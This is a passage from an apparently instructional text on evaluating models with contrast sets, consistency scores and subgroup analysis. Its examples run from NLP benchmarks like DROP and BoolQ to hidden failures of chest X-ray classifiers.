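For each dataset, Gardner and colleagues trained a model whose performance was at or near the best of the time on the original training set, then tested it on the original test set and the edited items. Most of the models were pretrained language models. RoBERTa, which appears four times, is an improved version of BERT.

| Dataset | Task | Model | Original score | Score on edited items | Contrast consistency |
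|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2 | Is a sentence about two photographs true? | LXMERT | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| IMDb | Is a film review favourable? | BERT | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| MATRES | Which of two events came first? | CogCompTime 2.0 | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| UD English | Which word does a phrase attach to? | Biaffine parser with ELMo | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Is an argument for or against a claim? | RoBERTa | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
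| DROP | Questions that need counting, sorting or arithmetic | MTMSN | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref | Questions that depend on what a pronoun refers to | XLNet-QA | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | Apply a cause and effect to a new situation | RoBERTa | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions from web searches | RoBERTa | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO | Is an answer about time plausible? | RoBERTa | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

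Most of the original and edited scores are percentages of correct answers, but those for DROP and Quoref are F1 scores, which here measure word overlap between the model's answer and the gold label. To calculate contrast consistency on these two datasets, the researchers counted an answer as correct if its F1 exceeded 0.8.

All ten models did worse on the edited items, by between 4.6 and 25.7 points. The IMDb and PERSPECTRUM models still passed nearly four fifths of their contrast sets, and Gardner's group concluded that they had already learned most of what the two datasets test. But we can't rank the datasets by these figures, because the tasks, models and edits all differ. BoolQ also has almost five edited questions for each pivot, while IMDb has one, which makes a BoolQ set harder to pass.

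The researchers attribute the drops to models having learned the quirks of their datasets. Lower scores alone don't establish this, but a breakdown of 100 edited DROP questions gives it some support. The model scored 67.5 F1 on questions with an extra reasoning step, 53.2 on those with a reversed meaning and 47.3 on those with a changed order of events. If the edits had lowered scores only by making the questions harder, the extra reasoning steps should have lowered them most. The largest drop instead came from changing the order of events, which usually adds little reasoning but breaks a pattern the model could use as a shortcut, that questions mention events in the order of the passage. However, only 25 of the 100 questions were of this kind.

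Creating the edits was fairly quick. Gardner's group reports an average of one to three minutes per item for most datasets, or about 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 items. DROP's 947 edited questions took 16 hours, including checks. The IMDb reviews were longer, and 588 of them took about 70 hours. Parsing took the longest per item, at 10 to 15 minutes per sentence.

### Why an ordinary test would miss the parser's mistake

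The parser passed only 17.3% of its contrast sets, getting both sentences right in 26 of the 150 pairs. It got 97 original sentences and 69 edited sentences right overall, so it got exactly one sentence right in 114 pairs, or 76%. Since there were only two reasonable attachments, it attached the phrase to the same word both times in those pairs. It seems to have had a fixed attachment for each combination of words, such as "demanded talks with", whatever came next.

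In an ordinary test set, a particular combination like this rarely occurs more than once. The parser gets that sentence right if its preference happens to fit and wrong otherwise, so the result looks like moderate accuracy on a difficult kind of phrase. To discover that the parser ignores the words after the preposition, researchers need two sentences that share an opening but differ in attachment. They would have to parse an enormous amount of text by hand to find many such pairs by chance.

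Averaging also hides the problem. A parser of the same design scores 95.7% on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of parsed sentences, because most links in a sentence are easier than these. That figure isn't directly comparable with 17.3%, because it comes from different text and training data and covers every word. Even on the unedited sentences, the parser got only 64.7% of the chosen attachments right, compared with about 79% for prepositions in general. Breaking down ordinary results by type of phrase could therefore have revealed that these attachments were difficult for the parser, but not that it was ignoring half of the evidence.

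### Results with later models

All of these models date from 2020 or earlier. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, tested two newer models on the DROP contrast sets. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from January 2025, scored 84.3 F1 on the original questions and passed 53.5% of the sets. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, scored 70.9 and passed 35.5%, slightly below MTMSN's 39.0% in 2020.

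The comparison with MTMSN isn't quite fair to the newer models. MTMSN was built for DROP, so it had learned the format of DROP's answers, whereas a general model can lose marks for a correct answer with extra words. On the other hand, the questions and answers had been public for years, so the newer models may have been trained on them.

Gill's group also tested the two models on CondaQA, a dataset about negation that included edited passages from the start. Each full set pairs one question with four versions of a passage. People answered 91.9% of the original items correctly and passed 81.6% of the full sets. The figures were 72.4% and 45.9% for o3-mini, and 78.8% and 48.5% for Llama. From single items to full sets, scores fell about 10 points for people and 27 and 30 points for the models, so the gap was still large in early 2025. Much stronger models have appeared since, and we can't infer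 from these results how they would do.

### Harder questions and wrong labels

A model could also do worse on edited items because they are harder than the originals or because some of the new labels are wrong. In either case, people should do worse too. Gardner and colleagues tested this on four datasets, using at least 100 original items from each and one edited version of each item. Team members answered items that others had edited.

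| Dataset | People, original items | People, edited items | People's drop | Model's drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 94.3 | 93.9 | 0.4 | 9.6 |
| PERSPECTRUM | 91.5 | 90.3 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| Quoref | 95.2 | 88.4 | 6.8 | 15.1 |
| ROPES | 76.0 | 73.0 | 3.0 | 15.2 |

On IMDb and ROPES, the models' scores dropped much more than difficulty for people would explain. Quoref is less clear because people lost 6.8 points there, so harder questions or faulty labels might account for nearly half of the model's 15.1-point drop. With about 100 items, sampling error could account for much of the human drop, but the true drop could also be larger.

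The check also left out six datasets, including DROP, MC-TACO and UD English, the three on which the models' scores fell most. The participants were researchers who knew what the study was about, and ordinary readers might have found more of the edits confusing. For example, one edited ROPES passage describes frogs as "difficult to see when on stormy days in the plants".

At least one of the published BoolQ examples looks mislabelled. Its passage is about the film *The Fate of the Furious* and mentions that the ninth and tenth films in the series will follow. The edited question is whether this is "the first of multiple movies", and the gold label is "true". But a reader would infer from the passage that it is the eighth film, which makes "false" the better answer. Such an error matters more in a contrast set than in an ordinary test, because a model that answers every question sensibly will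 fail the whole set. This label got through even though one person wrote the BoolQ edits and another verified them.

### What a pass can show

We can use an inequality to show why passing a contrast set proves little. Let $A$ be the share of pivots around which the model would answer every nearby input correctly, and let $C_k$ be its contrast consistency when each set contains the pivot and $k$ edits. If the labels are right and every edit counts as nearby, then

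$$A \le C_{k+1} \le C_k.$$

Adding an edit can turn a passed set into a failed one but never the reverse. BERT's 77.8% on IMDb, measured with one edit per review, is therefore an upper limit on $A$ for those reviews. Gardner's group reply that ordinary test sets and challenge sets can't prove competence either, and that an upper limit near the test items is often more informative than a score that shortcuts may have inflated.

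How far the true figure lies below the limit depends on how many ways there are to change the answer. Kaushik and colleagues had two workers independently revise each film review, then compared which parts of the text they had changed. On average, the parts both workers changed made up only about a quarter of the parts either changed, and about a sixth for the longest reviews. So two people given the same review and the same new verdict mostly make different edits, and a model that handles one edit may fail on the other.

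Experts may also overlook whole kinds of edit, because they write from a list of phenomena and the set can't test anything missing from that list. Gardner's group acknowledge that even experts' intuition won't reveal every gap, but they think a dataset's makers should already know what they want to test. This is a reasonable reply for a dataset with a clear purpose, such as MATRES, where the editors worked on tense, word order and words like "before". It is weaker for BoolQ, because its questions come from whatever people typed into Google, and the researchers say it has no clear set of intended phenomena. They changed adjectives, events and names as opportunities arose, for example turning "Does the president live in the White House?" into "Did George Washington live in the White House?"

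Gardner's group would like contrast sets to be released with new datasets, because people who write them later know how current models fail and may target those failures. All ten of the group's own sets came after the datasets, so they don't fully meet this standard. The group still considers such sets better than an ordinary test set alone.

### Training on edited pairs

Once a contrast set is public, developers can train on it, and later scores may then reflect familiarity with the editors' habits. Gardner's group deliberately gave their models no training examples made in the same way as the contrast sets, because such examples could offer a new set of shortcuts. *From Superficial Patterns to Semantic Understanding* (2025) reports an experiment that runs this risk. After a model trained on SNLI fell to 74.9% on a contrast set, the researchers trained it on part of that set and tested it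 on the rest. An improvement could come from a better grasp of inference or from learning how those particular edits look.

A fairer test is whether training on edited pairs helps with data from other sources, and for models trained on film reviews, it did. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT on 3,400 reviews, either all originals or half originals and half revisions. The mixed set raised its accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon product reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter posts and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews. It slightly lowered accuracy on the original film reviews, from 90.2% to 88.5%. Simpler models also mostly improved on the data from other sources.

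The results for inference were less encouraging. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa separately on the 8,300 pairs from Kaushik's study, on the roughly 1,700 of those pairs that were unedited, and on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. On MultiNLI, the model trained on all of Kaushik's pairs did better than the one trained on only the unedited pairs, but no better than the one trained on ordinary pairs. All of the models scored below 3% on the adversarial examples by McCoy's group, so training on edited pairs hadn't stopped the model from relying on shared words either.

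Part of the reason may be that edited pairs repeat most of the original text. The set with edits contained only about 70% as many distinct phrases of two to four words as the ordinary set. If editing a pair takes a worker as long as writing a new one, the money is at least as well spent on the new pair. Huang's group reports that Khashabi and colleagues (2020) reached a similar conclusion about reading comprehension.

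The model trained with edited pairs even did worse than either of the others on one test. Every sentence B in this test ends with "and false is not true", which adds a negation without changing the correct label. Huang's group suspect that the edits had strengthened the link between negation and contradiction. Kaushik's word counts make this plausible, because "no" was among the words that workers most often inserted into sentence B to turn an entailment into a contradiction. Using negation to write contradictions was also one of the habits that created SNLI's artifacts.

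Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, give a more general explanation. The words an editor changes are relevant to the label, so a model should use them. But other words are relevant too, and the model may not learn to use them if editors never change them. The edits can also strengthen false correlations already in the data. Both problems come from a lack of variety in the edits. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, used a language model to rewrite film reviews much more loosely, and in some settings these rewrites were better training data than people's minimal edits.

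These results concern training and don't count against contrast sets as tests. Huang's group still recommend edited items for evaluation. Because a small edit keeps everything else fixed, it is useful in a test but adds little variety to a training set.

### Writing the edits automatically

Writing edits by hand limits the size of a contrast set, so researchers have tried to automate the editing. This is difficult because a program has to determine the correct answer after each edit. As Gardner's group point out, a system that could reliably edit any question so that its answer changes would usually have to be able to do the task already.

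Geva, Wolfson and Berant (2021), in *Break, Perturb, Build*, found a partial way around this for reading comprehension. A model first breaks a question into simple steps, such as finding when each of two galleries was founded and then comparing the dates. Fixed rules then alter a step, for example by replacing the comparison with a subtraction. Another model turns the altered steps back into a question, so "Which gallery was founded first?" becomes "How many years apart were the galleries founded?" Finally, the method computes the new answer.

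Simple logic is often enough for that last step. If the original question was which of two singers is younger, the answer to "which is older" is the other singer. If the original answer was a number, the program can change the question to whether the number is higher than two and compute the "yes" or "no". When no such rule applies, a reading model answers the steps one at a time. The model was needed for only 5.8% of the DROP answers but for 61.8% of the answers for HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions combine facts from several places. The circularity that Gardner's group describe was therefore a minor problem for DROP and a considerable one for HotpotQA.

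The method produced over 61,000 questions from DROP's development set, covering 63.5% of the original items. Across three datasets, leading models scored 13 to 36 F1 points lower on the generated questions, and their contrast consistency was below 40%. However, crowd workers who checked a sample for Geva and colleagues found only 85% of the DROP questions valid, and 89% to 90% of those from the other two datasets. DROP's sets contained 11 generated questions on average, so if errors fell independently, only about one in six sets of that size ($0.85^{11}$) would be free of them. Consistency is therefore only meaningful on questions that people have checked.

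Large language models can now write the edits. Gill and colleagues refined their instructions for GPT-4 Turbo over many rounds so that it would produce questions and edits like those in DROP and CondaQA. Most of its paraphrases and removals of negation were valid, but the reasoning steps it added for DROP often weren't. Sixteen language researchers compared the model's edits, both valid and invalid, with human ones, without knowing which were which. For CondaQA, they chose the model's version at least slightly more often for every kind of edit, because it followed the guidelines more closely.

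The generated tests were nevertheless easier. After removing invalid and ambiguous items, Gill's group tested five models on both the human-written and generated versions. In one set of pairs, each pair consisted of a DROP question and the same question with an added step. GPT-4o answered both questions correctly in 34% of the human-written pairs and 60% of the generated pairs, while o3-mini did so in 60% and 76%. Llama was the exception. It scored almost the same on both versions of these pairs, and it was less consistent on the generated version of CondaQA. Edits that look cleaner to an expert can therefore make a weaker test, perhaps because language models write simpler and more regular edits.

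Some automated "contrast sets" contain no label-changing edits. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues, 2024) used language models to produce both label-changing and label-preserving rewrites, but built its contrast sets only from the label-preserving ones. Like Sanwal's synonym test, these sets measure whether a model is oversensitive to wording.

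### Checking labels with language models

Even edits written by people have to be checked, and it is tempting to use language models instead of human judges. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, tested this substitution on pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar or usage. A model passes if it gives a higher probability to the sentence meant to be acceptable than to the other. They used 348 English pairs, each judged by about 20 people, and 1,693 Quebec French pairs, each judged by 12. This let them identify pairs whose intended answer most people didn't support.

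Three current language models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna, judged the same pairs. When the models had to pick the better English sentence, they agreed with the human majority on 94% to 95% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. Yet they caught only 9% to 20% of the pairs with unsupported labels, while a single person caught 47%. When most labels are right, a judge who always accepts the intended answer will still agree with the majority on most pairs. Only 19 English pairs had unsupported labels, so the detection rates are imprecise.

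Tang and Qu then examined what happens if a benchmark's makers delete the pairs that a language model rejects. Their main filter had Gemini rate each sentence separately and rejected a pair if the intended sentence didn't get the higher rating. They tested ten small open models, with up to 9 billion parameters, on the pairs whose labels people supported. The models' accuracy was 18.9 points lower on the pairs that the filter rejected than on those it accepted. Deleting all the rejected pairs raised the models' scores by 5.6 points, whereas deleting the same number at random made no difference. In Quebec French, the filter removed 426 pairs, only 85 of which had labels that people didn't support.

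Some of this effect would occur with any judge, since pairs that a single person rejected were also harder for the models, by 13.7 points. But the gap was larger when Gemini was the judge, and larger still when the language models had to choose between the two sentences. Tang and Qu suggest that the model judges and the tested models have learned from similar text and therefore share preferences that people don't have. If so, the filter removes items because models get them wrong. They repeated the experiment in Dutch with the method fixed in advance and found a gap of 13.4 points, although there it wasn't clearly larger than the gap for a human judge. The filters distorted the ten models' scores, but none of them changed the ranking much.

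These are grammar tests with small models, so the number of points may differ for a reading comprehension contrast set. The same kind of risk still applies, because a contrast set is valuable for the items that people find clear and models get wrong. Tang and Qu recommend having several people judge the pairs that a language model rejects instead of deleting them.

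## How to read a consistency score

The parser described above attached 64.7% of the original phrases correctly but passed only 17.3% of its contrast sets. Consistency is nearly always lower than accuracy, so before drawing conclusions from this gap, we need to know how large a gap to expect from a model that has no particular trouble with small edits.

### Why consistency is lower than accuracy

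Let $\mathcal{B}$ be the collection of contrast sets, where each set $B$ contains a pivot and its edited versions. If $\hat{y}(x)$ is the model's answer to item $x$ and $y(x)$ is the gold label, then

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{|\{B \in \mathcal{B} : \hat{y}(x) = y(x) \text{ for every } x \in B\}|}{|\mathcal{B}|}.$$

A model fails a set if it gets any item in the set wrong. Suppose a model gets 90% of all items right and its mistakes fall at random. It will pass $0.9^2 = 81\%$ of pairs and only $0.9^5 = 59\%$ of sets of five, even though it is just as accurate on edited items as on the originals.

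For sets with one edit, consistency can be compared with a simple baseline. Let $p$ be the accuracy on pivots and $q$ the accuracy on edited items. If success on one is independent of success on the other, the model should pass a share $pq$ of the pairs. Gardner and colleagues don't make this comparison, but it can be calculated from their published scores. For the parser, $0.647 \times 0.460$ gives 29.8%, or about 45 of the 150 pairs, and it passed 26 (17.3%). For the model tested on ROPES, $0.477 \times 0.325$ gives 15.5%, and it passed 17.6%. The two models have almost the same consistency, but the parser is far below its baseline and the ROPES model is slightly above.

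A model that ignores the edits will have a consistency below the yardstick. With two possible answers, it gets exactly one member of each pair right, so its consistency is zero. If it is right on half of the pivots, its yardstick is 25%. A consistency well below the yardstick therefore points to a fixed preference like the parser's.

The phi coefficient, $\phi$, puts this gap on a standard scale. It is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no quantities, in this case whether the model got the pivot right and whether it got the edited item right. If $C$ is the consistency on pairs,

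$$\phi = \frac{C - pq}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}}.$$

A $\phi$ of zero means that the model's results on the two items are independent, and a negative value means that it tends to get one right and the other wrong. The parser's $\phi$ is −0.52 and the ROPES model's is +0.09. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) uses the same coefficient to compare a model's answers before and after an edit.

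### Relative consistency

In *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, Johnson and Marasović (2023) consider all the ways a model's correct answers could have been spread over the pairs, and count how many would give a consistency no higher than the one observed.

Suppose there are $n$ pairs, and the model gets $a$ of the $2n$ items right and passes $c$ pairs. If $a$ is no more than $n$, every correct answer could be in a different pair, so $c$ could be zero. If $a$ is larger, the $2n - a$ wrong answers can spoil at most that many pairs, which leaves at least $a - n$ intact. At the other extreme, the correct answers fill as many whole pairs as possible. Therefore

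$$\max(0,\, a-n) \;\le\; c \;\le\; \left\lfloor \frac{a}{2} \right\rfloor .$$

To count the arrangements with exactly $c$ passed pairs, first choose which $c$ pairs are entirely correct. The remaining $a - 2c$ correct answers must go into different pairs, since otherwise they would complete another one. Choose those pairs from the $n - c$ that are left, then choose which member of each is correct:

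$$m(c, a) = \binom{n}{c}\binom{n-c}{a-2c}\,2^{\,a-2c}.$$

There are $\binom{2n}{a}$ arrangements in total. If all are equally likely, the probability of passing exactly $c$ pairs is $m(c,a)/\binom{2n}{a}$. Relative consistency adds up these probabilities for every possible value up to and including the observed one:

$$RC(c,a) = \sum_{i \le c} \frac{m(i,a)}{\binom{2n}{a}}.$$

A model that gets eight of ten items right across five pairs must pass at least three pairs and can pass at most four. There are $\binom{10}{8} = 45$ ways to place the two mistakes. In 40 of them the mistakes fall in different pairs and the model passes three, while in the other 5 they share a pair and it passes four. Three is the lowest possible result, yet it gives a relative consistency of $40/45$, or 89%, so a high value means very little with so few pairs.

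Johnson and Marasović applied the measure to four of the 2020 results. The table adds the simple product for comparison.

| Dataset | Pairs | Product of the two accuracies | Observed consistency | Relative consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UD English (parsing) | 150 | 29.8% | 17.3% | About 0% |
| ROPES | 974 | 15.5% | 17.6% | 97.8% |
| PERSPECTRUM | 217 | 77.4% | 78.8% | 97.6% |
| MC-TACO | 646 | 5.3% | 8.0% | 95.2% |

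Almost any other arrangement of the parser's correct answers across the contrast sets would have given it a higher consistency score, whereas almost no rearrangement would have raised the ROPES model's score. The MC-TACO model passed very few pairs, mainly because it answered so few items correctly.

They also calculated relative consistency for UnifiedQA, an older question-answering model, on pairs of passages from CondaQA, the dataset about negation. The model passed 58.2% of pairs when the second passage was a paraphrase of the first, but only 42.9% when the edit changed what the negation applied to. Its accuracy was about 66% to 67% on both kinds of pairs. Relative consistency was 100% for the paraphrases and 17% for the other edits. A model that gives the same answer to both passages can pass a paraphrase pair, but it fails any pair in which the edit changed the correct answer.

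A higher relative consistency doesn't mean a model is better. In an example from Johnson and Marasović with 100 pairs, a model with 65% accuracy and 45% consistency has a relative consistency of 93.0%. A model with 75% accuracy and 55% consistency would be more useful in practice, but its relative consistency is only 37.1%. The measure also depends heavily on the number of pairs. The ROPES model's consistency is only 1.5 percentage points above the average over all arrangements, but its relative consistency is 97.8% because there are 974 pairs. With 150 pairs, the same scores would give a relative consistency of roughly 80%. $\phi$ doesn't have this problem, because it measures the size of the effect and not how surprising it is.

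### Scoring Winograd sentences in pairs

The Winograd Schema Challenge consists mostly of sentence pairs like the one about the trophy and the suitcase, but researchers usually scored each sentence separately. *Back to Square One* (Elazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gave credit only when a model got both sentences right, so a model that guessed would score 25% on average instead of 50%.

A RoBERTa model trained on Winogrande, a much larger collection of similar sentences written by crowd workers, got 89.7% of the original challenge's sentences right and passed 79.4% of the pairs. On Winogrande's development set, the figures were 71.5% and 58.5%. Neither drop suggests a special weakness, because squaring the accuracies gives expected pass rates of 80.5% and 51.1%. The model did about as well as expected on the original pairs and better than expected on Winogrande.

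Scoring by pairs lowered results much more for models without this training. Elazar's group replaced the pronoun with the correct noun and hid the word that differs between the two sentences. The model then had to choose "large" or "small" to complete "the trophy is too ..." in one sentence and "the brown suitcase is too ..." in the other. On Winogrande sentences converted this way, RoBERTa-large chose correctly 54.9% of the time but passed only 12.5% of pairs. All six models tested passed fewer than 25% of pairs.

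A model that guessed at random would have passed more pairs than RoBERTa-large did, although Elazar and colleagues describe its performance as random. RoBERTa-large must have got exactly one sentence right in $2 \times (54.9 - 12.5)$, or about 85%, of the pairs. In each of them it picked the same word both times, much as the parser kept the same attachment.

Scoring by pairs doesn't remove shortcuts that work on both sentences in a pair. When Elazar's group deleted the two candidate nouns from the original challenge's sentences, the trained RoBERTa model still passed 40.4% of the pairs. They interpret this as a sign of artifacts, and suspect that the model had also memorised famous examples such as the one about the trophy and the suitcase.

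Other researchers argue that all-or-nothing scoring is too strict. Winoground groups two pictures with two captions that use the same words in a different order. The model rates how well each caption fits each picture. To pass, it must rate the correct caption higher for both pictures and the correct picture higher for both captions. Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, show that random ratings would pass one group in six. They propose giving credit whenever the two correct pairs have a higher total rating than the two wrong ones, which random ratings achieve half the time. This change raises the score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 69.75% to 91.38%, and that of SigLIP-B16, a much smaller model, from 10.25% to 67%.

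Part of that increase comes from the higher chance level, since SigLIP's 67% is only 17 points better than guessing. Still, the result shows that a model can fail a group even when its ratings lean in the right direction. But the new score measures something different, because it relies on knowing that each caption belongs to exactly one of the two pictures. Users rarely send a request together with its contrasting version, so the stricter score is closer to what matters for reliability.

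### Unequal difficulty and larger sets

Relative consistency and the product of accuracies are both calculated as if all pairs were equally difficult. If some pairs are harder than others, consistency can exceed the product of accuracies for that reason alone. Suppose a model gets 90% of items right in the easy half of the pairs and 30% in the hard half. Its overall accuracy is 60%, so the product is 36%. But if its two answers in a pair are independent within each half, it gets both items right in 81% of the easy pairs and 9% of the hard ones, which is 45% of all pairs.

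This could account for the small surplus on ROPES. Another possible cause is that Gardner and colleagues required exact answers for accuracy on ROPES but accepted close matches (an F1 above 0.8) for consistency. The parser's shortfall is stronger evidence, because differences in difficulty between pairs would have raised its consistency.

The accuracies also need to come from the same items as the consistency score. Johnson and Marasović assume that a model does about as well on the pivots as on the full original test set. That assumption isn't needed for the parser, because its 64.7% was measured on the pivots. On IMDb, the published figures can't all describe the same reviews and the same answers. The model gets 6.2% of originals and 15.8% of edits wrong, so at most 22.0% of pairs can fail, and consistency should be at least 78.0%. The reported figure is 77.8%. The difference is small but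 larger than rounding can explain, and for other datasets a mismatch might not show in the published figures.

The problem is more serious for larger sets. For BoolQ, with almost five edits per pivot, multiplying the accuracies gives a pass rate of about 17% of sets, but the model passed 59.0%. This doesn't necessarily mean that it handled the edits well. In a yes-or-no task, every edit that changes the pivot's answer has the same new answer, so a model that keeps its original answer gets all of those edits wrong. This concentrates its mistakes in a few sets and leaves the others fully correct. On BoolQ, roughly 98 wrong answers to edited questions fell into at most 29 sets. Differences in difficulty between passages could also have contributed.

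A fixed preference therefore lowers consistency below the product for pairs but can raise it above the product for larger sets. Johnson and Marasović provide formulas for larger sets but generally recommend splitting such sets into pairs that differ in one feature.

Set size also affects comparisons between models and people. If mistakes on CondaQA's sets of four were independent and equally common on all four versions, scores would have fallen by about 21 points for people and 45 for o3-mini, instead of the 10 and 27 points reported above. Requiring every answer to be right lowers the score more for a model that starts with lower accuracy, so its larger drop doesn't by itself show that edits affect it more than they affect people.

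### How much a score can vary by chance

The sampling error of a consistency score depends on the number of sets, not the number of items in them. BoolQ has 339 edited questions but only 70 sets, so the usual 95% interval for its consistency score runs from about 47% to 71%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that such intervals are too narrow for small tests. In their simulations with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which for an observed share $\hat{p}$ of $n$ sets, with $z = 1.96$, is

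$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

For BoolQ, this gives about 47% to 70%, so the choice of method hardly matters. It matters much more for scores near 0% or 100%. If a model passed all 70 sets, the usual interval would have zero width, as if the model's true consistency were certainly 100%. The Wilson interval would run from about 95% to 100%.

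Calculating the interval for BoolQ's accuracy as if its 339 edited questions were independent would be a mistake. Bowyer and colleagues point out that some passages may be easier for a model than others, so its results on questions about the same passage tend to be correlated. Treating each contrast set as one observation avoids this problem, provided that different sets don't share a passage.

### Models that answer differently each time

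Most current language models choose their words partly at random, so they may answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of getting any item right. On a single run, it will pass about 90% of pairs and 77% of sets of five, even if the edits have no effect on it.

Running every item several times helps separate random failures from those that an edit causes. If a model gets the pivot right in all ten runs and the edited version wrong in all ten, the edit clearly affects that model's performance. If it gets each version right in nine runs out of ten, its failures on that pair are mostly random.

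Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, expresses the distinction as a sum:

$$\text{total variance} = \text{data variance} + \text{prediction variance}.$$

Prediction variance comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, and data variance comes from the choice of questions. Averaging over many runs reduces only the prediction variance. Running BoolQ's 70 sets a hundred times would give a precise score for those sets, but it wouldn't measure how the model would do on 70 others. When comparing two models, Wang recommends looking at their difference on each question, because both models answer the same easy and hard questions. The same approach works for contrast sets.

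Repeated runs still can't show whether a model reacts to an edit's meaning or to any change in wording. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, changed its answer in 14.9% of them, compared with 14.1% when they paraphrased one sentence instead. They then tested two Llama models on medical triage, with four kinds of edit and three decisions, for 24 combinations. In 14 of these, the answers changed more after the edit than between repeated runs of the same text. But in 12 of those 14, the effect was statistically indistinguishable from that of a paraphrase that changed a similar share of the text. With only 100 patient descriptions, the test could have missed small effects.

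A contrast set can help rule out sensitivity to wording if it includes a paraphrase of each pivot that changes about as much text as the label-changing edit. If a model reliably gets the pivot and the paraphrase right but the edited item wrong, sensitivity to wording is an unlikely explanation. A model that repeats the pivot's answer on the edited item has failed to respond to the edit, whereas a model that is unstable or sensitive to wording would also change its answers when the correct answer stays the same.

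## Edge cases that average accuracy hides

An edge case can be a rare input, such as a scan of an unusual disease, or a borderline input, whose correct answer would change if the input changed slightly. Some inputs are both, but an ordinary test misses failures on each kind for a different reason. A test set contains few rare inputs or none. It may contain many borderline inputs and still not show whether a model responds to the detail that decides the answer.

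### Why an average hides rare inputs

Suppose that 0.5% of the requests to a model are of a kind that it gets right only 20% of the time, and that it gets 97% of all other requests right. Its overall accuracy is

$$0.005 \times 0.20 + 0.995 \times 0.97 = 96.6\%.$$

Suppose a model gets 80% of one kind of request wrong, and that kind makes up 0.5% of both the test and the requests the model receives in use. Fixing this weakness completely would raise its overall accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, to 97%. A test with 1,000 items has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points at this level, so it probably wouldn't detect the improvement. But if the model handled a million requests a day, 5,000 would be of this kind, and it would answer 4,000 of those incorrectly.

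Rarer inputs may not appear in the test. If a kind of input makes up a share $g$ of requests, a random test of $n$ items contains none of them with probability $(1-g)^n$. For a share of 0.1% and 1,000 items, that is 37%. A test would need about 3,000 items to have a 95% chance of including one, and a single item gives very little information about accuracy. Measuring accuracy on this kind of input to within about ten points takes around 100 examples, which would require about 100,000 items drawn at random. Collecting 100 examples deliberately takes much less work, but someone first has to realise that this kind of input exists.

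### Hidden subgroups in medical images

Medical imaging has a well-documented case of an unlabelled subgroup. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model that reads chest X-rays, trained on a public collection of 112,120 images labelled for 14 conditions. One of these is pneumothorax, in which air gets between the lung and the chest wall and can make the lung collapse. Doctors usually treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that shows up on the X-ray.

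A radiologist reviewing the model's mistakes noticed that many of the cases it had missed had no drain. The researchers labelled the test images for drains and calculated the model's AUC for each group. (AUC is the probability that the model scores a random image with the condition higher than a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5.) The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The model had probably learned to use the drain as a shortcut, but a drain means that a doctor has already found and treated the problem. The model did worse on untreated cases, which are the ones that can kill.

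About 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain, so they dominated the average. The published figures are not entirely consistent. If the researchers had compared both groups with the same images of patients without pneumothorax, the overall AUC would be the weighted average of the two groups' AUCs, 0.91. The discrepancy is much smaller than the gap between the groups.

The same paper reports a similar but milder problem with hip fractures. A model detected 98.1% of 643 fractures but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. Subtle fractures made up 6% of all the fractures but roughly a third of those the model missed.

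An overall score can hide poor performance even on a common subgroup. In a collection of bone X-rays, degenerative joint disease accounted for 43% of the abnormal images. A model's AUC was 0.76 on these and 0.91 overall. Part of the gap may come from the gold labels, which marked only 60% of the degenerative cases as abnormal. Oakden-Rayner's group consider this failure unlikely to matter to patients, because the disease is seldom an urgent finding.

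The researchers describe three ways to look for such groups:

- **Labelling subgroups in advance.** Experts list the groups that matter and label the test set accordingly. They will miss any group they don't think of.
- **Reading the mistakes.** An expert looks for patterns in what the model gets wrong, as the radiologist did with the drains. A very rare group may produce too few mistakes to form a pattern.
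- **Clustering.** Software groups the images by the model's internal representation of them, and people inspect the groups with the most errors. For pneumothorax, 84% of the images in a low-error group had drains, compared with 17% in a high-error group. On the bone X-rays, the method barely separated the known subgroups.

*Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises developers to evaluate each relevant subset independently, which requires records of which image belongs to which subset. But according to *Beyond Metadata* (2026), the failures that matter to doctors don't always follow the categories in those records. For example, *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* reports that models classifying mammograms were more likely to miss an abnormality if it involved architectural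 distortion, a disturbance in the pattern of the breast tissue. Misses were not significantly associated with race or breast density, so splitting the results by those two alone would not have revealed the problem.

### CheckList

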